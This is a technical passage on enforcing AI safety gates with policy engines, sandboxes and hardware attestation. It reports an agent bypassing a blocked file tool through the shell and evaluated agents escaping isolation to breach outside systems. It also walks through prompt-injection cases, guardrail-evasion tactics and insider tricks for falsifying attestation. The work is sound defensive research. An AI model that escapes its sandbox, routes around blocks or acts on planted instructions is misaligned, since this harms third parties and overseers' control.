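The broker enforces approvals without judging them. If the admission service approves a malicious proposal, the broker will carry it out. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built an engine called FORGE that makes the decision itself, using rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. One of their rules is:

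```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Under this rule, the gate refuses action *a* if *a* sends something outside the organisation, carries sensitive data, and may have been influenced by untrusted material. Further rules spread the labels, so anything that depends on a tainted event is also tainted.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker, and the agent obeys by reading a confidential file and preparing an email. FORGE has recorded which events could have influenced which others, so it can trace the email back to both the supplier's document and the confidential file, and it blocks it. An email based on a public document alone would go through. The engine doesn't need to check whether the document looks suspicious. On a finite set of facts,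 evaluation always ends and gives the same answer, and a denial overrides any permission.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Each configuration went through five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In all the configurations below, the system also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

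| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With FORGE, rules on each action's sources | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| With FORGE, stricter information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The engine stopped most of the attacks that got past the simple defence, but the agent now failed about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it used to complete. The stricter rules added almost no security and halved the remaining usefulness. With the first set of rules, mean running time rose from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds. The decision itself accounted for little of this increase; it took under a millisecond on another benchmark.

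Rules don't always make an agent less useful. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, completion rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent across three models with FORGE. When FORGE blocked an improper booking or cancellation, it returned the reason, so the agent could correct its mistake.

The engine's verdict is reliable only if the facts and rules it receives are correct. Palumbo and colleagues include in their trusted computing base the code that intercepts actions and the code that records dependencies, and they assume that the policy matches what its author meant. If a language model translates the policy from English, they don't guarantee that the translation is correct, so people have to check it.

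Some facts can only come from a classifier, as in condition (b). *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deterministic engine can underestimate the combined risk when it converts each classifier score into a yes or no. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45 per cent probability of containing confidential information and another 25 per cent. With a cut-off at 50 per cent, the engine treats both as harmless. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one message is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59 per cent, and depending on how they are correlated it could be as high as 70 per cent. The paper's method calculates an upper bound on the probability for the whole sequence of actions and applies the cut-off to that.

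This is an improvement when the uncertainty isn't caused by an attacker. However, the method assumes that attackers can't influence the classifier's error rate, which is what people do when they try to get a dangerous answer past a safety classifier.

### A check qualifies only for the path it covers

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) audits eleven kinds of agent defence against James Anderson's three requirements. Four work through the model's input or its training, such as rules in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or markers around untrusted text. None of the four is tamperproof or verifiable. System-prompt rules also fail the requirement that nothing can bypass them, because the text they are supposed to control reaches the model in the same input and can override them.

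The other seven operate outside the model, and Li and colleagues judge all of them tamperproof and impossible to bypass. Only three get full marks for being verifiable: a language for runtime constraints, FORGE-style formal policy enforcement, and a sandbox around the whole agent. Li and colleagues graded the designs by reasoning about each one and did not measure how often attacks succeed.

Their experiments on three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, show that whether a check works depends on the path an action takes. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, but the agent can also run any command through a shell, which has no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Five runs is a small sample, but one is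 enough to show that the check can be bypassed.

FORGE similarly covers only the tool calls and network libraries that its developers have connected to it. Palumbo and colleagues state that it doesn't cover code that opens a raw network connection. In their AgentDojo tests, the few attacks that still had some effect despite the blocked tool calls worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check.

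Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a language model as the monitor. Li and colleagues tested how these monitors fail, using malformed replies, errors and long silences, and the action stayed blocked in all ten combinations. But the monitor reads a proposed action that the agent wrote. Li and colleagues didn't try to write text that would persuade the monitor to approve something harmful, so how hard that would be is unknown.

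### When the purpose only shows later

Any small monitor can check amounts, addresses and signatures, but whether an action is authorised often depends on what the user wanted, which is not in the request. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a software project by following an online guide. The guide tells it to install a script that will run automatically before each change is saved to the project's history. Many legitimate projects do this, and an attacker's script may look no different until it runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The monitor can't refuse all such scripts without breaking ordinary work, but if it allows them, it also lets in the attacker's script.

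KAIROS runs the agent in a small virtual machine. All changes to the project folder and all network requests must pass through a monitor on the host, whether they come from a tool, a shell command or a script the agent wrote. This closes the route through the shell that defeated Gemini CLI's file check. The monitor can release an action, refuse it or hold it for a later decision. A held file change goes into a temporary copy that only the agent can use. A held request waits at the boundary while the agent continues with a placeholder reply. In the example, the monitor holds the script, the agent runs it, and the policy blocks its attempt to send the key. Another language model or a person then reviews the whole sequence and discards the script. Nothing held can leave the virtual machine before this decision.

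On AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. The agent completed 85.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, against 82.7 per cent with no defence, a difference too small to count as an improvement. When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse every action it would otherwise have held, security stayed about the same but completion fell to 42.7 per cent. Holding actions therefore recovered nearly all the usefulness lost by refusing them. The agent model and the attacks differed from those in the FORGE tests, so the two sets of figures can't be used to rank the systems. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request.

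There are three reservations about these results:

- The attack tests used an adapter that turned the benchmark's simulated tool calls into events. A monitor at the real boundary receives only file operations and network requests, which carry less information about what the agent is doing.
- Waiting isn't always possible. If the agent needs the answer to a request before it can continue, someone has to decide at once. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, completion under attack was 37.1 per cent, against 55.5 per cent for an undefended agent.
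- The language model that decides held cases can be wrong. Against an attacker who kept rewriting the planted instructions, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, mainly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

Hempel and colleagues leave this deciding model outside their trusted computing base because it can't override a refusal or let an action bypass the monitor. In a compliance gate, the model belongs inside the trusted computing base, like Sharma and Shah's classifier. The designer then has to trust the model, but knows exactly which decisions depend on it. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the policy alone released 83 per cent of actions.

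### Refusing an unapproved weights file

A release gate can be bypassed much like a runtime gate. Suppose a model has failed condition (a), and an engineer under pressure copies its weights to the production servers by hand. A check in the build pipeline doesn't catch this, because the file never went through the pipeline. The loader on each serving machine has to refuse the weights, because it is the last component to handle them before the model serves customers.

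Common tools check earlier than that. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) explains that Kubernetes can verify signatures when it admits a new program. It adds that the verifiers examine the container images (packaged software) named in the program's description. Most models aren't packaged that way, and the serving software downloads their weights separately. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but checking those signatures on the download path "remains manual". A cluster that rejects all unsigned software can therefore still load a model that nobody approved.

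The approval also has to cover the entire release bundle, not just the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and configuration files, which people often change after signing the weights. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it at the time of use prevents the attack, though open model collections rarely do this. For the example gate, the bundle would include the prompt template, the safety classifier and its cut-off score, since a change to any of them could invalidate the test results.

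In a sound release gate, the test machine signs an approval that contains the hash of the bundle, the version of the test and the verdict. The loader computes the hash of the files it has read into memory, because someone could swap the copy on disk after the check. It looks for a valid approval with the same hash, does not start without one, and logs the attempt either way. Fine-tuning after the test changes the hash, so the old approval no longer applies. Palumbo and colleagues enforce a comparable order in a coding assistant, which can't publish code until security scans have covered every recent edit.

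People who work for the developer can change each of these settings. Engineers can edit the pipeline, and cluster administrators can exempt a program from the admission check. The most sensitive setting is the public key that the loader uses to verify approvals, because whoever replaces it can approve any model with a key of their own. If an outside body holds one of two keys needed for an approval, the developer can't approve a model alone, but it can still install a loader that doesn't require a signature. Encrypting the weights, and releasing the decryption key only to a machine that has proved it runs the approved loader, would make that much harder. Even then, the loader can't control copies of the unencrypted weights on machines that the developer hasn't declared.

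### The model under test can attack the gate

A gate's approval is only as reliable as the test behind it, and a capable model may interfere with the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from real systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into other outside environments, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. In its own account, OpenAI refers to dangerous actions that no human directed and concludes that safeguards must operate as fast as the agents do.

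The test environment therefore belongs in the trusted computing base. A model that can get out of its environment may be able to reach the machine that computes its score, and under condition (a) a lower score is a pass. If the scoring rule counts cheating as failure, the model can also lower its score without touching the scorer, by finding the answers on an outside system. Whatever the verdict, a release gate can't prevent harm the model does to other people's systems during the test.

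The people who supervise the test belong on the list as well. According to Axios, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Under that procedure, the test continued unless someone chose to end it. It would be safer for an alarm to halt the evaluation until a named person has justified restarting it.

The environment should hold no credentials for real systems, and a device that the model can't configure should block outgoing connections. Scoring and logging should run on separate machines. Li and colleagues found that in the most permissive mode all three coding agents could rewrite their own settings and two could also rewrite their own transcripts, so a transcript stored next to the model is poor evidence of what it did. Before the test, a verifier can run an ordinary program inside the environment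 to try every known way out. This will find careless configuration mistakes, but a model with strong hacking skills may find a way out that neither the developer nor the verifier thought to try.

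## How remote attestation shows which check ran

A loader that refuses unapproved weights assures a regulator only if the regulator can tell that the developer installed it. Remote attestation lets someone verify from a distance what software a machine loaded. The machine produces a report signed with a key held in its hardware, which is designed to prevent the owner from extracting the key. Attestation supports two of the four claims behind a verdict: that the check ran correctly, and that it ran on the model in service.

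### From start-up to signed report

Suppose the developer runs the test for condition (a) in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. A regulator wants to know whether the approved test software produced the score.

The evidence begins at start-up. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing control to it. The firmware hashes the boot loader, the boot loader hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel hashes the test software. The hashes go into a measurement register, which software can't set to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

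new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If the register starts at zero, then firmware F, boot loader L and kernel K produce

R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(F))
R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(L))
R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(K))

If the developer replaces K with an altered kernel, R₃ will be different. The altered kernel then controls the machine, but its hash went into the register before it started to run. Hiding the change would require finding an input that returns the register to the expected value, which is computationally infeasible. The verifier has to trust whatever takes the first measurement, because nothing measures it. On Intel's TDX, a technology for confidential virtual machines, this is the processor together with a module that Intel supplies.

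Under measured boot, a machine with an altered kernel still starts normally but records a different value. The regulator still has to obtain that value in a form the developer can't forge.

The regulator sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and the virtual machine places it in the report field reserved for user data. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a framework for attesting operations on large language models, describes the next steps on TDX. The processor puts the measurements and the user data into a report and adds an authentication code, computed with a key that software can't read. The developer's host software then carries the report to the quoting enclave, a separate Intel program on the same machine, which checks the code to detect any edits made on the way and signs the report. The developer can't replay an old report, saved when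 the approved software was running, because it won't contain the new nonce.

The regulator next checks who signed the report. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The key that signed the report has a certificate signed by another key, which has its own certificate, and so on up to a root key that Intel publishes. This rules out a report from ordinary software that imitates a TEE and signs with a key the developer generated.

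Finally, the regulator compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of software it has approved. This rules out a genuine chip running the wrong program. Bicakci notes that the strength of the evidence depends on how up to date the reference list is. If the list still includes a version with a known vulnerability, the developer can install that version, exploit it, and pass every check.

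Language models do most of their computing on a GPU, which is separate from the CPU and has its own firmware. In the design by Chantasantitam and colleagues, an NVIDIA H100 GPU produces a signed token about its own configuration, and the virtual machine includes the token in its evidence. The CPU and GPU communicate over an encrypted channel. Without the token, the developer could attach an ordinary GPU and change the results in its memory.

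Remote attestation assumes that the signing keys have stayed inside the chips and that the measurement covers the parts of the software that matter.

### Releasing keys only to approved software

A valid report proves that one approved machine exists, but the developer could use that machine to answer regulators and do the real work on another. To address this, the approved software usually creates a key pair inside the TEE and puts the public key in the report's user data field. The private key never leaves the TEE, so only the attested software can read messages encrypted with that public key.

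Key release adds enforcement to remote attestation, which on its own only provides evidence that somebody must read and act on. The owner of a secret keeps it encrypted and hands over the decryption key only after checking the attestation report. A machine that has loaded the wrong software doesn't get the key and can't do the job.

How far this restrains the developer depends on whether it already has the unencrypted weights. When a company runs its model on somebody else's servers, encrypting the weights works well because the server's operator has no other copy. A developer that runs its own gate normally has the unencrypted weights because it trained the model, so it doesn't need anyone to release a key. For the key to bind the developer, an outside body would have to hold it, and training would have to take place in TEEs that never output the unencrypted weights, which would be a big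 change to how developers work.

A developer can't overrule outside parties that withhold data it needs. An auditor can release secret test questions only to the approved test software. A hospital can encrypt its patients' records so that only an attested server with an approved model can read them, which prevents a developer from doing the hospital's work with a different model.

The trusted computing base also includes the service that makes the release decision and everyone who can edit that service's reference values, so the service has to be outside the developer's control.

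### An attested test

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) apply both techniques to a gate much like condition (a). They assume a model provider that won't share its weights, an auditor that shares its test code and questions only with a regulator, and machines that neither of them controls. The design has three protocols, each of which begins with a TEE creating a new key pair and attesting to it.

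1. **Prepare.** This step is optional. The provider encrypts the full model to the TEE's key. The TEE decrypts it, quantises it (stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory), and returns the smaller model to the provider in encrypted form.
2. **Audit.** The provider sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps hostile code in the test or the model from interfering with the rest of the system, and gives out a single aggregated result.
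3. **Inference.** A TEE that will serve users downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. It then loads the model, hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the attested one. A user encrypts a prompt to the TEE's key and gets back a response with an attestation.

The attestations from the first two protocols go into a transparency log, a public record in which people can detect later changes or deletions. Together with the user's attestation they form a chain:

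| Protocol | What the attestation ties together |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Hash of the full model, hash of the smaller model |
| Audit | Hash of the tested model, hash of the test code and questions, result |
| Inference | Hash of the served model, prompt, response, audit result |

A user can follow the hashes from the last row upwards to verify that this response came from a model that got this result on this test, without seeing the weights or the questions. The regulator, who has the questions, can check that their hash is correct.

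The inference protocol checks the model's identity but not its score, so it will serve a model that failed and notify the user of the failure. One more line of code, which shuts the TEE down if the result is over the limit, would turn the notice into a gate. Each audit also takes place in a fresh TEE with new keys, so the auditor has to release the questions again for every run. The auditor can therefore count the runs, and a developer can't secretly run the test ten times and submit the best result.

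Only an aggregated result leaves the TEE. This protects the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, but it also prevents anyone from reading the model's answers. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on recognising which attempts were cheating, and a single number would have hidden that. The TEE could encrypt the full answers to the auditor's key, but a dishonest auditor's test code might then use them to smuggle out parts of the model.

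Schnabl and colleagues write that the audit attestation binds the model and the test to the result, but in their published pseudocode the hardware signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and the program publishes the result separately. Someone who copied the pseudocode unchanged would have a valid attestation that the test ran, but the developer could still change the score. They also leave replay prevention out of the pseudocode and say that real systems need it.

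### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which cannot use a GPU. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, stored at 4 bits each. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects), a summarising test, and a test of whether provocative messages draw out toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

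| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Plain CPU, 4-bit model, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Plain CPU, 4-bit model, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 compares the cost of the plain CPU with that of the GPU. The enclave slows the model by only about 10 per cent, but it costs over twice as much as the plain CPU because it has to share a machine with the host system, so the user must rent a larger one. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the lack of a GPU.

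For a release gate, time is a bigger problem than money. A test that makes the model write ten million tokens would cost $580 in the enclave, which is trivial for a developer, but it would take one enclave about 63 days. The developer can divide the work among many enclaves. This doesn't help a runtime gate, because the chatbot would still write only one or two words a second, which few customers will accept.

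### A compressed model is a different model

The prepare protocol exists because the enclave has limited memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the provider can deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of the compressed one is a valid approximation. But the attestation from the prepare step shows only where the compressed model came from, not that the two models behave alike.

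Suppose the test in condition (a) gave the same scores as MMLU did here, and the rule allowed release below 54 per cent. The compressed model, which scored 51.4 per cent in the enclave, would pass, while the full model would fail with 58.9 per cent. (One sentence of the paper gives the full model's score as 54.6 per cent, which would also fail.) If the developer then served the full model, every signature and hash in the chain would be correct, but the gate would have released a model over the limit.

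It isn't clear how much of this gap is a real difference in knowledge. The enclave's score rises to 57.4 per cent without the roughly one in ten answers that the scoring program couldn't read, so the compressed model may have known some answers but failed to give them as a single letter. The set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, and with 500 questions each score has a margin of error of about four points. The two versions barely differed on the toxicity test, where the compressed model gave toxic replies to 12 prompts (2.4 per cent) and the full model to 13 (2.6 per cent). Compression can therefore change results a lot on one test and hardly at all on another, and a verifier can't know which without testing both versions.

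A developer that wants to pass could widen the gap by choosing a worse compression method, which would lower the score. Fixing an approved method in the attested software would prevent this, but requiring the developer to serve exactly the weights that passed would be simpler. Schnabl and colleagues expect TEEs with GPUs to make compression unnecessary for a model of this size, but not for models too large for one GPU.

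### Attesting other steps in a model's history

An audit result is one example of a property attestation, a signed statement that a given computation on given inputs produced a given output. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) presented the first general framework for making such statements about machine learning models with TEEs. The statements cover the make-up of a training set, the training run, the model's accuracy on a test set and individual predictions. Each statement contains hashes that let a verifier link it to others. If an accuracy statement and a prediction statement contain the same model hash, the prediction came from the model with that accuracy. For questions that no computation can answer, such as whether a test set is good, an outside body signs a certificate for the test set's hash.

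The verifier's list of approved programs specifies what each program is allowed to claim. For example, the verifier won't accept a claim about training data from the program that measures accuracy. This precaution is useful for gates because a developer could otherwise get a harmless program approved and then use it to sign test results.

Duddu and colleagues note that attestation statements guarantee that a computation took place, not that it was correct. An attested training run can prove that the developer used a particular privacy technique, but the attestation will be just as valid if the code has a bug.

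The framework ran on small classifiers, the largest with under 15 million weights. Attesting the accuracy of a model added at most 0.35 per cent to the running time. Attesting a single prediction added far more in relative terms, because the hardware took 23 to 32 milliseconds to produce each attestation, while the smallest model otherwise needed less than one millisecond per prediction. Duddu and colleagues reduced the added time by having the TEE create a signing key at start-up. The hardware attests to that key once, and ordinary software then signs each prediction with it, which took between 0.2 and 5 milliseconds. By their timings, the total added time fell from between 40 and 3,955 per cent to between 17 and 117 per cent, and much of the remaining time was spent hashing the model again for every prediction. A runtime gate with millions of responses a day would need this shortcut and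 would also have to avoid hashing the whole model for every response.

Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the approach to language models on a TDX machine with an H100. Their evidence for a test contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test set and the resulting score, plus the GPU's token. The tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model to read, needs to be included because a developer could ruin a model's score by changing it alone. The evidence omits the wording of the prompts and the rule for grading answers. Those have to be fixed inside the measured software, or the developer can vary them between runs.

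Large datasets raise a difficulty of their own. They often stay on disk while the program reads records in random order, and the developer controls the disk. If the TEE hashed the whole file first and read the questions later, the developer could swap some of them in between. The solution is to hash each record at the moment the TEE reads it, and to combine the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the order:

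MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

M is the collection of records the TEE read, M_b is the number of times record b occurs in it, and h maps each record to an element of a large finite field, in which the multiplication takes place. The order in which the TEE reads the records doesn't affect the product, but a changed, missing or repeated record does. Each record also includes its index, so the host can't answer a request for question 7 with question 12.

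Each record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds to hash in this way. Running MMLU on the full-precision Llama-3.1-8B took 7.7 minutes without the evidence and 7.9 with it when the questions fitted in memory, and 7.8 and 8.8 minutes when they stayed on disk. All four runs used a machine already in confidential mode, so the differences show the time added by producing the evidence, not by the TEE. Even so, the prototype of Schnabl and colleagues now looks like an upper limit on the overhead of an attested test. A proof for a single prompt is still slow. It raised the running time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, and almost all of the increase came from hashing the weights. A session of 50 prompts needs only one such hash, and its running time rose from 227 to 256 seconds.

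In this protocol, whoever requests an operation supplies the random number, and other verifiers can examine the evidence afterwards, so a single report can serve any number of regulators and customers. But a developer that requests its own test also chooses the number, so outsiders can't use the number to determine when the test took place. The auditor should therefore request the test instead.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

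Condition (b) requires evidence about every response, and the developer may not want anyone to inspect the system that produced it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a wrapper, a public program containing an open-source guardrail that checks an AI agent's inputs and outputs. The TEE first loads and measures the wrapper. The developer then loads its private agent as secret input, and the wrapper passes all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. For each response, the TEE signs an attestation containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the prompt and response. A user can compute the expected measurement from the public code, so the agent can stay secret.

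The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The tests simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a random byte of the attestation (100 trials), and the response (100 trials). The user's check detected every change. This confirms that the prototype uses hashes and signatures correctly, but it doesn't test whether an agent can bypass the wrapper from inside.

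The TEE doesn't measure the agent. Jin and colleagues recognise that if a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run its own commands, the agent could send out unchecked text with a valid attestation. They suggest letting developers load only prompts and other non-executable material. This would suit a simple chatbot, but many agents consist largely of the developer's own code.

The TEE added 25 to 38 per cent to the time for guardrail checks and responses, and each attestation took a further 98 milliseconds. Responses typically take two to three seconds, so a person chatting with the agent would hardly notice the delay. The machine with the TEE cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the machine without it, but that machine was one of the smallest that Amazon rents out, at about one cent an hour. The enclave needed the larger machine because it keeps all its software in memory.

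A more serious limitation is that the content-safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models that others host. The attestation therefore proves that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and acted on the reply, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced the reply, so OpenRouter and the company hosting the model stay in the trusted computing base. An encrypted connection to a known certificate can establish which service answered, but not which model it used. In a developer-run gate, the classifier would probably sit on the developer's own servers, and if those were unattested, the developer could make them answer "safe" to everything. The classifier therefore has to run inside the attested system, which for a model with eight billion weights in practice means a TEE with a GPU.

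A perfectly attested classifier can still be inaccurate. In these tests, Llama Guard 3 recognised 54 per cent of the unsafe content, so it would let through about 46 of every 100 unsafe messages, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. Of the content it flagged as unsafe, 41 per cent was safe. The guardrail has to be public for users to verify its measurement, so a dishonest developer can try phrasings on its own copy until it finds some that the guardrail misses, and then build those into the agent. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents its proof while giving misleading advice.

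They conclude that nobody should interpret or advertise proof of guardrail as proof of safety. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and considers best practice, since most users can't judge one from its code. A regulator could make that judgement for them by naming an approved classifier and a minimum detection rate in the rule. But this doesn't help against a developer that searches for the classifier's blind spots, unless the regulator also searches for them and updates the classifier when it finds any.

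### Changes after launch

In all of these systems, the hardware measures the software when it starts, and that software then reports what it does. The reports are accurate only if the software stays unchanged after it is measured. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may replace the weights in memory after the program has hashed them, or redirect a request to another model on the same machine. In both cases, the measurement stays the same and the program keeps signing its reports.

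Such an attack needs a flaw in the approved software, and flaws in machine learning libraries are common. The owner of a server normally has good reason to fix them, but a developer that runs its own gate might prefer to keep one. It could then send its server a specially made request that changes what the server does without changing any hash in the evidence.

The EVOLVE system adds a monitor to the virtual machine's firmware. A modified compiler builds the serving software so that most memory writes, and every jump whose destination is computed at run time, go through the monitor. Suppose the machine holds a small and a large model, and a user asks for the large one. The monitor then lets only the large model's code, and the library code it uses, write to the output area. It keeps four flags: the requested operation began, it finished, no forbidden write occurred, and no forbidden jump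 occurred. The signed report contains the input, the output and the flags, and is valid only if all four flags are set. If the small model's code tries to write the answer, the monitor blocks the write and clears a flag, so the user can see that something went wrong.

Each request took an average of 1.07 times as long as normal for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, with a worst case of 3.73 times. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so the slowdown is greatest for models that write often and compute little in between. Chantasantitam and colleagues proved mathematically that the functions that check each write and jump meet their specifications, but they didn't verify the rest of the monitor.

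No one can yet use this for a language model on a GPU. The largest model tested was 29 megabytes and ran on a CPU. The monitor can't observe what a GPU writes to its own memory, and the drivers for secure communication with NVIDIA's GPUs need an operating system kernel, which the current design doesn't have. Until somebody solves these problems, anyone verifying a large model has evidence of what software the machine loaded, but has to rely on the quality of that software for what happens afterwards.

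## Shrinking and inspecting the attested software

A matching measurement shows that a machine loaded the software on the verifier's list, but not that the software does its job properly, since an inference engine with a back door has a hash like any other program. The hash may also cover a program but leave out the settings that control it. A verifier therefore needs to know what went into the hash and what the hashed code does. Reading the code to find out what it does is practical only if there isn't too much of it.

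### What the measurement leaves out

Some of the best public evidence comes from a review of Private Processing, a service Meta built to run WhatsApp's AI features, such as message summaries, in confidential virtual machines so that Meta can't read the messages. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the service before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) describes the results. Six consultants did the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code and to running machines. They assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers, which is close to the situation of a developer-run gate. They found 28 issues, eight of high severity. Several would have let someone change what a machine did while its attestation report stayed valid.

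One of these concerned configuration files, which the virtual machine read at start-up from a disk that the host supplied and the measurement didn't cover. The files could set environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. One of them, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra library into a program before anything else. An insider could have put a malicious library on the disk under the name "evil.json", in the folder for transparency proofs, so that the start-up script would copy it into the machine. The insider could then have pointed LD_PRELOAD at the file to run it with full administrator rights. In a compliance gate, a library like this could change every "unsafe" from the classifier to "safe" without altering the classifier's hash. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters and no unusual symbols.

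Start-up arguments need the same care. If someone starts the inference engine with an argument that limits answers to 50 tokens, the model will do badly on the test in condition (a), but the engine's hash will still be correct. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the hardware's launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's start-up arguments. It doesn't cover the arguments of programs that start later, so those must be fixed in the measured files.

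Another high-severity finding involved ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what devices a machine has. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. They can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. The consultants created a table for a fake device and used it to write a value they chose to an address they chose in the protected machine's memory. The measurement didn't include the tables, so it stayed the same. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that compares the tables with an expected hash, and the launch measurement now covers that hash.

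A hash can also be ambiguous about the files it does cover. For weights and prompts, Meta hashed each file in a folder and then hashed the results together in alphabetical order of the file names:

folder hash = H(H(file 1) ‖ H(file 2) ‖ …)

The folder hash didn't include the file names. Suppose an approved folder holds a good safety classifier in "classifier.bin" and a weak one, kept for comparison, in "old.bin". The developer renames the good one "archive.bin" and the weak one "classifier.bin". The contents are still hashed in the same order, so the folder hash doesn't change, but the machine now loads the weak classifier. Hashing the names along with the contents would prevent this. Meta left the issue open because it said these files can't contain code that runs on the machine. The audit's summary lists the issue as resolved, but its detailed review lists it as unresolved. Meta's reasoning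 makes sense if the aim is to stop code from leaking messages, but it doesn't help a compliance gate, which has to stop a developer from swapping one set of weights for another.

A file of model weights can also contain code. Meta's servers originally loaded models from pickle files, a Python format that can include instructions that run when the file is loaded. Hess and colleagues point out that attackers can disguise these instructions, which makes a model file harder to review than source code. Meta has since moved to a library that doesn't accept pickle files.

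When the weights are hashed also matters, so a release gate's loader hashes them in memory rather than on disk. Meta also wants to update applications and models without rebuilding the whole virtual machine, so software inside the machine loads them after launch, checks their hashes and adds them to the attestation. The hardware attests to this software, which then attests to everything it loads. Hess and colleagues reviewed the plan and warned that an application that broke out of its container (the restricted area it runs in) could report false measurements for itself.

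The check on late material didn't work at first. When the consultants altered a file, the checking program printed an error and stopped, but the main service still started. The engineers had written a setting to make the service depend on the check, but the tool that built the machine's image didn't process it. The system therefore didn't refuse by default, and nobody would notice this in normal use, when every file is correct.

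Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) attributes its findings to gaps in implementation and deployment rather than to the idea of a TEE, and considers other projects likely to repeat them. It recommends negative testing, which checks whether a system refuses bad inputs. To test a gate this way, the verifier can list everything the machine reads, change one item at a time, and start the machine after each change. Either the measurement should change or the machine should refuse to run. If neither happens, the developer can alter that item undetected.

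### From source code to binary

A measurement is a hash of the binary that a machine runs, but people read the source code. Somebody has to show that the binary was built from that source.

In the system that Trail of Bits first examined, an engineer compiled the bootloader by hand and put it in an internal storage folder, where the build process collected it. The bootloader checks a 32-byte hash of each start-up file. Hess and colleagues describe how a malicious engineer could have substituted a bootloader that compares only the first 4 bytes. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so the engineer could keep making small changes to a malicious start-up file until those 4 bytes of its hash match. All normal tests would still pass. The altered bootloader would enter the public record as part of a legitimate update, and nobody would have source code that reveals the difference.

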